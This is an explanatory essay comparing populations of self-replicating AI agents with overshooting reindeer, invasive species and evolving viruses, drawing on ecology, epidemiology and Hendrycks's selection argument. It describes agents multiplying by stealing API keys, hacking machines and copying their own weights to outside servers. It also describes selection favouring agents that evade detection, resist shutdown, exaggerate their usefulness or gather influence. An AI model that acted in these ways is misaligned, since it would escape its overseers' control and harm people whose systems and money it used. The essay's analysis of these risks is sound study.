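# Fast-growing, poorly adapted AI agents and the comparison with plagues and invasive species

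## What the argument says and the biology it uses

Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence compare AI with living things that spread too fast, such as a plague, a cancer, or a species that people carry to an island where nothing eats it. The comparison is about what would happen if AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps to complete a task, could start more agents. A set of running agents that can gain and lose members is called an AI population. In one version of the comparison, a powerful learning system would be dangerous because it would be so new to the world. It would multiply quickly without a long history of living within its surroundings, and it could ruin those surroundings, the people in them, and eventually itself.

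No single founding text sets this version out in full. The five premises below assemble it from parts that different authors supply.

1. A learning system gains abilities that let it, or copies of it, multiply.
2. It enters an environment with few checks on its growth.
3. Whatever process rewards the system registers success sooner than the damage appears.
4. The population therefore grows past what the environment can bear.
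5. People share that environment, and the harm reaches them before the population fails or anyone corrects it.

Large AI populations already exist, though people start and stop them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Under the first premise, however, the agents themselves must add members. Crawley and Tanaka write that agents could do this by stealing the keys that programs use to buy access to a model, breaking into computers and running freely downloadable models there, copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, or recruiting AI systems that are already running. In their count, a copied file or captured machine adds to the population only when it yields another active system that can help add more, and a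 controller and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system.

How bad the outcome would be depends on the last premise. Reindeer that strip an island of food starve, but people elsewhere are unaffected. Agents would harm people by depleting something people also need, most obviously computing power and network access. Losing those would be a disaster for a modern economy, but it would fall short of human extinction. An argument for extinction would also have to involve harm to electricity supplies, industry or the climate.

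### How populations grow

Growth is exponential when each member adds new members at a constant rate, so that the increase is always proportional to the number already there. Crawley and Tanaka write it this way for agents that work independently:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents and τ is the time one attempt to add agents takes. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members because budgets run out, access lapses, or defenders find the agents and shut them down. If a success adds two agents and one agent in ten disappears per interval, the population grows when more than one attempt in twenty succeeds and shrinks when fewer do.

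This equation has no ceiling. Crawley and Tanaka assume that compute, credentials and recruitable systems never become scarce over the range they model. Real environments have a carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely, and the simplest equation that includes one is the logistic:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity and r the growth rate of a very small population. The term in brackets is close to 1 while the population is small and falls to zero as N reaches K, so growth slows and stops. The table below follows three imaginary populations that start at 100 and would double at every step if nothing limited them. The logistic populations have a carrying capacity of 10,000. In the last column, growth slows according to the size of the population two steps earlier.

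| Step | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 773 | 788 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,750 | 3,059 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 7,237 | 10,837 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 9,942 | 25,928 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 10,000 | 23,758 |
| 11 | 204,800 | 10,000 | 3,899 |
| 12 | 409,600 | 10,000 | 0 |

After three steps the populations are nearly the same size, so an observer can infer almost nothing from early growth about where the ceiling lies or whether the population will exceed it. By step 9 the delayed population is more than two and a half times its carrying capacity, and three steps later it is extinct. Overshoot depends on speed as well as delay. A population that grows by a tenth per step, under the same two-step delay, levels off without ever passing the ceiling. The argument needs its premise about late damage because fast growth with prompt feedback produces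 the orderly growth shown in the middle column.

The delayed column is still milder than many real cases because its carrying capacity stays fixed. In the usual ecological sense, overshoot means that a population grows past its carrying capacity by depleting a stock, such as slow-growing food. A crash usually follows. In *What Comes After Downsizing*, an essay on shrinking human numbers, Hames credits the term to William Catton and gives the standard example, the reindeer of St Matthew Island, whose numbers collapsed in the single winter of 1963–64.

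Under an Allee effect, individuals do better in larger populations. In the strong form, a population below a threshold size dies out. The effect is named after the ecologist Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka argue that AI agents could show the strong form. If agents that collaborate succeed more often as their number rises, then the constant q in the equation becomes a probability that grows with N, and a small group of agents can shrink while a larger group of equally able agents grows.

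### Invaders and infections

An invasive species is one that people bring to a new region, where it spreads and does harm. Examples include rabbits in Australia and the brown tree snake on Guam. A common explanation is that the newcomer has left its predators and diseases behind, while the local species have no defences against it. The premise about an environment with few checks is based on this explanation. But an invasion need not involve overshoot, because an invader can wipe out its competitors, settle at a stable number and stay for good.

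Epidemiologists describe spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one case causes when everyone is susceptible. At an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R0 is below 1, the outbreak dies out. R0 describes only the start of an epidemic, since people who recover with immunity can't be infected again. At an R0 of 3, new infections begin to fall once two thirds of the population is immune. The counterpart in the agent equation is κq/μ, the number of agents that one agent adds in its lifetime if it adds κq per interval and lasts 1/μ intervals on average. The population grows when this ratio exceeds 1.

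Virulence is the harm a pathogen does to its host, and biologists usually measure it by how much the pathogen raises the host's death rate. It differs from R0. Rabies, for example, kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes from person to person, while colds spread easily and kill few people. The two are still linked, because a dead host usually stops infecting others. The next section gives the formula that relates them.

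### Two meanings of "adapted"

Here, "adapted" means suited to persist in an environment, not just to multiply in it for a while. Ordinary speech blurs this distinction by calling any species that is doing well "well adapted". The reindeer of St Matthew Island were able to multiply there but not to persist. A poorly adapted agent can therefore be very capable. The argument requires a capable one, since a feeble newcomer would die out before it did much damage.

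Natural selection does not guarantee that the two abilities go together. In *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) restates Darwin's reasoning with a qualification: when creatures vary and most of them die, the survivors' offspring come to fit the environment in which that selection took place. They will not necessarily fit a new environment, or one that their own numbers change.

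Much of the disagreement over AI arises because writers have different abilities in mind. Those who fear overshoot imagine agents that multiply well but persist badly, while Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, fears agents that do both well.

### Three readings of the comparison

The biological comparison is an alternative to a more familiar story about AI catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, summarise that story and attribute its clearest form to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this story, the power of AI grows steadily until one system can improve itself. That system, which has a goal and a plan, soon outperforms all others by many orders of magnitude. It turns on its creators, hides on the internet while it gathers strength, and ends up as a "singleton", a single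 power that governs the world.

In the overshoot scenario, both people and the AI agents lose. The damage comes from the sheer number of agents, and none of them needs to be smarter than a person or want to harm anyone. The research group AI Impacts argues that in the more familiar scenario, an AI that killed everyone at once, starting from something like present society, would probably doom itself too. An AI that plans ahead would therefore have a reason to wait. In a population without a common plan, no one weighs that reason on behalf of the whole, so the population can destroy itself, as algal blooms commonly do.

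A second reading treats AI as a newcomer that outcompetes the residents. Much as in the superintelligence story, something that lasts displaces people, but this happens through many systems and many human decisions. In Hendrycks's account, firms and armies adopt whichever agents work best and give them increasing authority. The newcomer in this reading is well adapted, so the premise that it eventually fails no longer applies.

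The remaining comparison is with infection, in which something spreads from system to system and uses each one to reach the next. Turchin and Denkenberger describe computer viruses with some elements of AI, able to adapt to many kinds of hardware and to write convincing messages that trick people into installing them. Such a virus could be far below human level in most respects and unable to improve itself. The danger would depend on how much hardware it reached and what that hardware could do. They also raise the possibility of a "multi-pandemic" in which many AI viruses appear almost simultaneously. If billions of autonomous robots were open to attack, they think human extinction could result. In this comparison, harming the host can help the infection spread, whereas an overshooting population gains nothing by ruining its food supply. *the convergent dynamic we missed*, a forum essay about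 AI components that replicate, uses the parasite toxoplasma as an analogy, though it acknowledges that the analogy is incomplete. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, and when a cat eats it, the parasite reaches its next host.

All three readings give intelligence a smaller role than the familiar account of AI risk does. *Modelling the Threat from AI* makes the point most directly, treating biological-style agency, a living thing's capacity to use its surroundings to maintain and reproduce itself, as a nearer threat than superintelligence. It notes that bacteria and slime moulds had robust agency long before anything could think, but grants that current AI systems have only the goals that people assign to them. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose work the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, focus on evolvable AI, meaning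 AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and so undergo selection. They suggest that the point at which such systems can evolve towards greater complexity may be a more critical milestone than the arrival of human-level AI.

### Where the argument comes from

Blackmore's chapter, submitted in December 2007 to a NASA volume on culture in the cosmos, is the nearest thing to a founding text. It is about replicators, meaning information that some machinery copies. Genes are the oldest on Earth, and memes, the habits, tunes and techniques that people copy from one another, came next. Blackmore proposes a third kind, "temes", which technology copies, and expects machines to take over the copying, varying and selecting in turn. She argues that each new replicator endangers whatever produced it, because it multiplies whenever conditions allow, regardless of the effect on anything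 else. She compares it to a parasite in a new host. The parasite may fail to take hold, kill the host, or evolve with it into something stable. She adds that pathogens tend to be more dangerous when they pass between unrelated hosts than when they pass from parent to child.

Blackmore's chapter shares several premises with the argument. Her worst case is a technological replicator that gets out of control, damages the planet beyond repair through overuse of resources, climate change or nuclear accident, and obliterates "all life as well as itself". The species that released it does not realise what it has done until too late. The chapter's examples are search engines, evolutionary algorithms and the internet at large, rather than AI agents. Blackmore also concedes that technology does not yet carry its own copying machinery as organisms do, since books do not contain printing presses. She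 does not treat dying with the host as the usual result. She thinks it is perhaps more likely that humans would die and bacteria and insects would survive, and she allows for self-repairing machines that outlive everything else.

*Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a blog post by a former enthusiast for memes, dismissed as "handwaving" a magazine article in which Blackmore proposed the third replicator. The objection weakens her wider theory more than it weakens the argument about AI agents. A population can overshoot whether or not tunes and recipes are replicators, because it only has to add members faster than it loses them. *Replicators*, a later forum post, narrows her claim in this way and treats self-replicating AI as the point at which technology might stop depending on people to reproduce.

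The argument also draws on cancer. *superintelligence is cancer*, another forum essay, imagines a film of bacteria in which some cells shed their limits on size, ageing and self-destruction and then consume everything around them. It notes that cancers often kill their hosts, but its moral is hopeful. Cooperating cells went on to build animals, and people could likewise gain more from better cooperation than from building a superintelligence. A reader objected that cancer loses "to malthus", meaning the exhaustion of resources, and not to normal cells, which is the overshoot argument. The essay's author partly agreed, but pointed out that bodies also catch many faulty cells before they multiply. A forum commenter called random developer calls cancer "the relevant model" for a different reason, arguing that selection would wear away a system's alignment with human purposes much as it rewards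 a cell that stops serving the body.

Interest in populations of AI has grown lately. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 post, still treats superintelligence as a worry but predicts that "a self-replicating ecology of digital life" will arrive sooner. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Of the argument's five premises, the one about reward arriving before damage has the least support in this literature and is largely a reconstruction. Blackmore's remark about creators who understand too late comes closest, but it concerns what people notice rather than what a learning system is rewarded for.

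People take four views of the comparison. Some accept the argument roughly as it stands and think the danger comes from growth without adaptation. Others think the danger comes from good adaptation, because selection would favour the AI systems best at surviving and spreading, even if that harmed people. A third group replies that AI systems are more like bred organisms than wild ones, because people still decide which systems to copy. They think the danger would begin only if the systems became feral, with blind selection based solely on survival and copying. Sceptics think biology is the wrong guide, because AI systems differ too much from organisms in how they arise, copy themselves and change.

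## First view: fast growth without adaptation is the danger

On the first view, newcomers are dangerous because they are inexperienced. A long-established population has been through bad years, which eliminated the lineages that could not survive them. A newcomer may have lived through only good years, and it can bring habits that worked well in its old home but ruin the new one before selection removes them. The application to AI agents is largely a reconstruction, and most of its steps rely on an analogy between the agents and animals or viruses. The evidence about the animals and viruses themselves is much better, though biologists still argue over the most famous case.

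### Why the damage shows so late

Suppose an environment starts with its maximum of 10,000 units of a resource and renews up to 100 units a year. Each agent uses one unit a year, so the carrying capacity is 100 agents. The population starts at 10 and doubles every year while there is enough for everyone.

| Year | Agents | Units left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 10,000 |
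| 5 | 160 | 9,940 |
| 7 | 640 | 9,180 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 8,000 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 5,540 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 520 |
| 11 | 10,240 | 0 |

In year 9, the population is about 25 times the sustainable number, but every agent still gets a full ration and more than half the stock remains at the end of the year. By the end of year 10, only 520 units remain. Renewal brings the stock to 620 units in year 11, but more than 10,000 agents compete for it, and the population crashes.

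A larger starting stock of 20,000 units would delay the crash by only one year, because each doubling uses about as much as all the earlier ones together. If growth stopped in year 9 and the population held steady at 2,560, it would still run short in year 12. To prevent the crash, growth would have to stop by year 4, when there are 80 agents and the stock is full. Once the stock has visibly fallen, only a cut in numbers can prevent the crash.

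This strengthens the argument's premise that fast growth is rewarded early and does its damage late. Any process that rewards agents for each year's growth would favour doubling for ten years. A planner that considered the current year and the next two would not see the shortage coming until the start of year 9, when halting growth would delay it by only one year. Competition would not favour restraint in the meantime either. A lineage that grew by half each year would have 256 members in year 9, compared with 2,560 doubling agents, and would starve with them when the shared stock ran out.

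Developers do train AI systems with short horizons. In reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, designers often multiply a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay, so a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. Developers may also score an agent only once, when its task ends, so that any later damage doesn't affect the score. But a short horizon also limits the danger, because an agent that gets no credit for anything after its task has no reason to leave descendants. It would copy itself only if the copies helped finish the task, or if some later selection process, outside its training, kept the agents that had happened to multiply.

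The example also needs a stock that can be used up. It is not obvious what that would be for an AI population, and this step of the comparison rests on resemblance alone. Computing time is a poor candidate because an unused hour is lost and the next one arrives regardless, so a population limited only by computing time would crowd its environment without depleting anything. A backlog fits better, such as passwords leaked over many years or old machines that nobody has updated. Agents could live off such a backlog in numbers that each year's new leaks would never support, and they would fail when it ran out. The harm to people would depend on what the agents had done with the machines in the meantime, and it could be large or small.

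### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The standard field case comes from a 1968 paper by the biologist David Klein, which Lee (2023) reproduces in *Note to File*. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on St Matthew, a 128-square-mile island in the Bering Sea, as a food reserve for the men at a radio station. The men soon left. The island had no wolves, and a thick mat of lichen, the reindeer's main winter food, covered the ground.

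Klein estimated the herd at about 1,350 in 1957 and counted 6,000 in 1963. When he returned in 1966, he found 42, all but one of them apparently female, and no young. The long bones he examined had no fat left in the marrow, a sign of starvation. He judged from the size of fetuses among the remains that the animals had died in late winter, most likely in February and March 1964.

The herd still looked like a success in 1957, and only the state of its winter range suggested otherwise. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) reported average growth of 34% a year up to 1957 and described the sampled animals' condition as excellent. Females then weighed 24–53% more than reindeer in domestic herds. But the lichen was already badly depleted on the most heavily used winter ground. By 1963 the island had 46.9 reindeer per square mile, while the published estimates that Klein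 cites put the safe limit for reindeer range at between 13 and 18. The lichen mat on St Matthew's old winter range was seldom more than 1 centimetre deep, compared with 8–12 centimetres on neighbouring Hall Island, which had no reindeer.

Klein blamed the combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals competing for what was left, their poor condition after a summer of that competition, and one of the worst winters on record. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005) argue in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* that the winter alone caused the crash. They found that Klein's evidence for falling birth rates came from a mistake. He had compared 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 with 60 in 1963, but the 1957 figure came from a small sample with too many calves in it, and better data give about 60 in both years. They estimate that the herd grew by 32% a year for 19 years without a serious slowdown.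 They add that caribou in the Canadian Arctic have crashed at very low densities. On Bathurst Island, 83% died in the winter of 1996–97, though there had been only about one animal per 33 square kilometres beforehand.

Miller and colleagues note that 2.6 metres of snow fell that winter on St Paul, another island in the Bering Sea, and argue that a similar fall on St Matthew could by itself have killed 99% of the herd. But according to Klein, the reindeer on St Paul survived the same winter well. Ice might explain why the St Matthew herd fared worse, since a hard crust keeps reindeer from digging down to their food, but nobody was on the island to record whether one formed. Klein later re-examined the question with two climatologists. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they concluded that extreme storms and record snow had cut an already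 stressed herd off from the food it had depleted.

The dispute weakens one part of the first view and supports another. If Miller and colleagues are right, a terrible winter was the main cause of the best-known crash in ecology. They accept that the herd would eventually have run short of food, but expect that to have taken years, and the herd on St Paul did take twelve years to fall from its 1938 peak almost to nothing. The one-year crash in the stock example follows from the assumption that every agent eats a full ration until the food is gone. But if the herd was still growing at full speed with its lichen nearly finished, the food supply gave no useful signal, which fits the argument about newcomers. Klein takes a position between these two, arguing that a population that has eaten its reserves can look healthy and still have nothing to carry it through a bad season.

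Klein also suggested that introduced animals might behave like this because of the new environment or the "lack of plasticity of the introduced species". Caribou, which are the same species as reindeer, rely on their surroundings to keep them from destroying their food. On the mainland they migrate, and wolves hold their numbers down. The reindeer on St Matthew had nowhere to migrate and no predators.

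But a lack of shared history does not always end in a crash. Klein lists rats and mice that settle at steady numbers on islands worldwide, and reindeer on South Georgia that had apparently levelled off at about 4,000. Wolves that reached Isle Royale, in Lake Superior, settled at a number their prey could support. By contrast, Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes two pairs introduced in 1960 that grew to 13 wolves within four years, reduced the deer population, and had dwindled to a single wolf by 1968. So how well adapted a wolf is depends on the island.

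Klein argued that several different checks, such as predators, competitors and limited food, bring a newcomer under control gradually, while a single check does so late and abruptly. Applied to AI agents, this explanation weakens the first view more than it supports it. Agents loose on the internet would face cloud companies that cancel accounts, owners who wipe infected machines, and bills that somebody has to pay. These checks are largely independent, and some would act long before any resource ran out. The case for alarm would have to be that none of them developed alongside agents that can change their methods, so they might all fail at once. That is possible, but the reindeer are not evidence for it.

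### When a harsher strain spreads faster

A pathogen can damage its surroundings without any shortage of food, because its surroundings are a living host. How much damage pays depends on how many fresh hosts are within reach. The usual formula is

R0 = b/(d + v)

where b is the rate at which one infected host infects others when everyone is susceptible. Virulence, v, is an added death rate, and d is the rate at which infections end for every other reason, such as recovery or an unrelated death. An infection lasts 1/(d + v) on average, so R0 is the rate of transmission multiplied by how long it goes on.

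Virulence involves a trade-off because a strain that multiplies faster inside its host spreads more readily but also kills sooner. If virulence only shortened infections, the mildest strain would always win. In an invented example, d = 1 and b = 4√v, so quadrupling the virulence doubles the transmission. R0 is then 4√v/(1 + v), which peaks at 2 when v = 1. At the start of an outbreak, however, the strain that grows fastest has the advantage. The number of infections grows at the rate b − d − v, here 4√v − 1 − v, which peaks at v = 4. The strain with v = 4 has an R0 of only 1.6 but a growth rate of 3, while the strain with v = 1 has a growth rate of 2. Each case of the harsher strain leads to fewer new cases, but sooner. If both strains started with the same number of cases, the harsher one would have about 20 times as many as the milder one after three units of time.

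As hosts die or become immune, transmission falls in proportion to the share of hosts still susceptible, and the order reverses.

| Hosts still susceptible | Growth rate of the milder strain (v = 1) | Growth rate of the harsher strain (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 62.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |

An open environment therefore favours the more harmful strain at first and the milder one later, even if neither strain changes. The more harmful strain is badly adapted only to the later conditions.

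The formula also undermines the older idea that parasites always become harmless in time. According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, this claim by the pathologist Theobald Smith was hugely influential until evolutionary epidemiologists challenged it in the early 1980s. In the example above, the strain that does best in the long run still doubles the rate at which infections end, by killing hosts. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes a consensus among theorists that, where the trade-off holds, virulence is higher while susceptible hosts are plentiful and falls as the disease becomes established. The trade-off may not hold at the very start, though. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes that a pathogen that has just entered a new species may spread so poorly that some early mutations improve its transmission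 without any drawback.

### A virus of bacteria

Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested the prediction with phage λ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The ordinary virus often inserts itself into the bacterium's DNA and lies dormant, so the host passes it on whenever it divides. A mutant with a single change in one gene usually bursts the host instead, releasing new viruses to infect other bacteria. The experimenters set up eight continuously fed cultures with equal numbers of bacteria infected by each type. At the start, about 1% of the bacteria were infected in four of the cultures, and nearly all were in the other four.

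In the cultures where only 1% of the bacteria were infected at the start, the mutant quickly outnumbered the ordinary virus, and its share kept rising for about seven hours. After roughly ten hours nearly every bacterium was infected, and the mutant's share was already falling. In the cultures that started full of infected bacteria, its share fell from the beginning. In a second experiment, which added a starting level of 10%, the mutant's share again peaked higher when fewer bacteria were infected at the start.

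This is direct evidence that an open environment can favour a more destructive variant for a time. It is weaker evidence for the formula b/(d + v), because the mutant's harshness hurt it mainly by removing its chance to be inherited when its host divided, and the formula leaves inheritance out. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later fitted a fuller model to the same data and estimated an R0 of 2.20 for the mutant and 1.48 for the ordinary virus, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Despite its higher estimated R0, the mutant lost in the long run to the ordinary virus, which could persist with almost no fresh hosts, whereas in the worked example above the strain with the higher R0 won.

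### Myxoma in rabbits

Myxoma virus shows the same thing happening across whole continents, and it is the best case for the first view. In the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes a harmless lump in the skin, and mosquitoes that probe the lump carry the virus to the next animal. The virus killed up to 99.8% of infected European rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* explains why. The virus had evolved proteins that hold back the tapeti's immune system just enough for the lump to persist. The same proteins overwhelmed the European rabbit's immune system altogether, so the virus did not need to become more aggressive to be this deadly.

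*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes what followed. In 1950 Australian scientists released the virus at five sites to see whether it could control rabbits, an introduced pest. It spread poorly and seemed to die out, as it had in earlier trials. In December it reappeared and swept across much of the south-east, killing tens of millions of rabbits by one rough estimate and 99–100% of them in some places. A landowner released another strain in France in 1952, and after it reached Britain, the wild rabbit population there fell by an estimated 99%.

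Slightly weakened strains of the virus took over within two years of its release, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, even though people kept releasing the original strain. The weakened strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick them up. Researchers graded the virulence of field samples by infecting laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species and had never faced selection by the disease.

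| Grade | Rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the released strain) | over 99% | up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

Grade 3 strains were the most common for the next 30 years. In laboratory tests, mosquitoes spread grade 4 best, because the virus stayed plentiful in the skin for a long time. Grade 1 killed its hosts too early, and the rabbits' immune systems soon brought grade 5 under control. Kerr and colleagues think grade 3 did better in the wild because the rabbits were becoming more resistant, so a strain had to be more virulent to spread as well. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers gave one standard strain to young rabbits that had never been exposed to the virus. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%.

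The virus and the rabbits came to coexist, but the virus did not become harmless. In one experiment with fleas, the best sources of infection were rabbits that lived with the disease for several weeks before dying of it, while rabbits that recovered passed on little. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were still only perhaps 5% of their level before the virus was released in Australia's farmland, and 25% in drier country. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) tested strains collected between 2012 and 2015 and found several that again killed every susceptible laboratory rabbit, this time through an immune collapse that let bacteria spread through the body. They attribute this to an arms race between the virus and resistant rabbits.

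Newcomers are also not always most harmful at the start. Hawley, Osnas and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Patterns of Increased Virulence in a Recently Emerged Wildlife Pathogen*, found that a bacterium that infects North American songbirds became more virulent after it emerged, separately in two regions. In this case, better adaptation brought more harm, as the second view would predict.

Myxoma is also famous because the virus took hold. Kerr and colleagues suspect that when viruses jump between species, many die out in the new host species because it transmits them poorly or its members die too soon. Poorly adapted newcomers usually fail. The first view concerns those that fit well enough to spread but badly enough to do damage, and the myxoma case doesn't show how wide that range of adaptation is.

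### From hosts to machines

In the AI version of this trade-off, the hosts are computers. Then b is the rate at which an agent on one machine starts new agents on others, d is the rate at which owners replace or switch off machines for ordinary reasons, and v is the extra rate at which owners wipe machines because the agent's activity exposed it. An agent that uses all of a machine's capacity may spread faster but also be caught sooner. Such agents should outcompete quieter ones while vulnerable machines are plentiful, and the quieter ones should take over as those machines run out.

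This only works if the agents vary and pass their differences on. Exact copies of one model running the same instructions include no harsher or milder strains, so selection can't produce the early advantage for the harsher strain or the later softening. Agents could create variation by rewriting their own instructions or by giving different tools and notes to the agents they start. But even if they can multiply, they might not pass on these differences faithfully enough for selection to work.

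A more troubling difference is that an agent could harm people without hurting its own chances of survival. A virus that kills its host loses chances to spread, which eventually favours milder strains. An agent is at risk of removal when it is discovered. If it drained a stranger's bank account from a computer whose owner noticed nothing, the harm would not shorten its stay. Selection would favour agents that did less damage to the machines they occupied, or hid better in them, but it would not protect anyone else. So even if the biology carried over perfectly, the kind of evolution that made myxoma less deadly would protect people only where harming them led to discovery.

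The number of separate environments also matters. Myxoma could die out in one valley and persist in the next, which gave slower-killing strains a chance to outcompete deadlier ones. Kerr and colleagues remark that in a single place, a highly lethal strain can win by arriving first and leaving no rabbits for the others. The reindeer had only one island and one chance. A population of agents spread over many separate networks would be more like the virus, while one that depended on a single cloud provider or a single flaw in widely used software would be more like the herd. The second kind might fail before its agents had time to adapt. It would also be easier to shut down, since whoever controlled the provider or fixed the flaw could end it.

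### Good at spreading, bad at foresight

The remaining step in the argument is that an agent could be skilled enough to break into a computer and start a working copy of itself there, yet bad at judging what a hundred thousand such copies would do to the network a month later. These are different skills, and training could easily improve one faster than the other. A developer can check within minutes whether a program runs, but checking whether a plan was wise means waiting for its consequences or simulating them, so there are far fewer examples to learn from. This difference in feedback is real, but no study of animals or viruses shows that it would leave agents with this combination of strengths and weaknesses.

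Knowing about overshoot is not enough to prevent it. Unlike the reindeer, an AI agent built on a language model has probably encountered the story of St Matthew Island in training, and it could easily do the sums in the stock example. But if one agent held back in year 5, it would leave more for agents that did not, and the crash would arrive on almost the same date. Fishing crews often understand that a fishery is failing and go on fishing, because the fish they leave will go to someone else.

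AI agents have one way to avoid this problem that fishing crews lack. Copies of a single model, given the same information, tend to reach the same decision, so if one concludes that it should stop multiplying, most of the others may stop too. A mixed population built on different models for different owners would not have this advantage. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so if one puts the limit at 2,500 agents when it is really 100, the others will too.

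## Second view: the danger is AI that adapts too well

On the second view, competition keeps replacing poorly adapted AI systems with better-adapted ones, so a population of agents won't stay poorly adapted long enough to ruin itself, and the lasting danger comes from the replacements. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between developers is enough to cause this. In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher extended the worry to AI systems that copy themselves.

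### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), each version must resemble the one before it (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't refer to genes or cells, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three. He predicts that firms, armies and private users will want different agents for different jobs, developers will build new agents by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers will drop agents that work badly.

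For Hendrycks, retention requires only that the next version of an AI system take something from the current one. The system does not have to copy itself, and nobody has to copy it exactly. Web browsers meet this condition. Internet Explorer died out after its users ran into too many broken pages, and Chrome spread so well that its rivals now imitate it. Hendrycks's argument can therefore work even if people do all the copying, whereas the overshoot argument requires agents that multiply on their own.

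But browsers have been through decades of this selection without becoming dangerous to their users, so meeting the three conditions can't be enough to make AI dangerous. The danger depends on which traits spread, and Hendrycks argues that selfish ones usually do. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. The lions don't know this, but selection still favours the killing, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

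In his AI example, companies give agents open-ended jobs and some rules. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a careless one only tells its agent not to get caught. The careless company's agent has all its rival's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it tends to do better and other firms adopt it. For similar reasons, Hendrycks also expects selection to favour agents that, for example, seem more useful than they are, are hard to switch off, or gather influence.

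Over many generations, a small advantage is enough for one kind of agent to become the majority. Suppose 1% of agents follow the looser rule, and at each update firms copy them 10% more often than strict agents. The loose agents become the majority after 49 updates, which would take about four years with monthly updates and seven weeks with daily ones. Hendrycks thinks a generation of AI could eventually last minutes or less. But if inspectors also catch and withdraw 10% of the loose agents before each update, their growth relative to strict agents is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share shrinks. So the argument holds only if inspection will usually be too weak or too costly to cancel the advantage.

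Hendrycks supports that claim with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its designers could read. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but engineers understood less about how they worked. This history is good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but much weaker evidence for selfishness, since the chess programs that learned for themselves were no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

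Hendrycks also considers whether AI systems might cooperate with people for the same reasons that animals cooperate with each other. Animals help others that can return the favour, but AI systems that surpassed people at everything would gain little from such an exchange, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. A gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. Copies of one model are as closely related as possible and are unrelated to people, so kinship would lead AI systems to favour one another. Hendrycks also doesn't want to rely on intelligent machines becoming moral, because that would require reason to be able to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for people, and the machines to act on them.

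The point about favours applies only to AI far more capable than people, because Hendrycks accepts that a system of roughly human ability might still have reason to cooperate. The point therefore concerns a later stage than the story of the careless company.

### Many invaders, no mastermind

Hendrycks doubts that a single AI system will leap from incompetence to mastery of everything. He expects many systems that gradually improve at particular jobs, partly because specialists working in parallel get more done. Such systems would be more like an invasive species than the familiar single-minded optimiser, which is dangerous because of its goal and would be safe with a better one. Rabbits harmed Australia without meaning to, by eating and breeding well where little held them back. A few rabbits with smaller appetites would have made no difference. Similarly, Hendrycks warns that if some developers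 build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete the altruistic ones.

The resemblance is limited. Australians lost control of their rabbits, but firms would keep installing AI agents deliberately because each one was profitable. AI agents also need people to run power stations and replace broken hardware, while rabbits never needed Australians. Hendrycks replies that people will gradually hand over such work, until agents are so involved in electricity and finance that removing them would do harm. This danger comes from people's dependence on the agents, and Australians never depended on rabbits in that way.

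### When AI becomes evolvable

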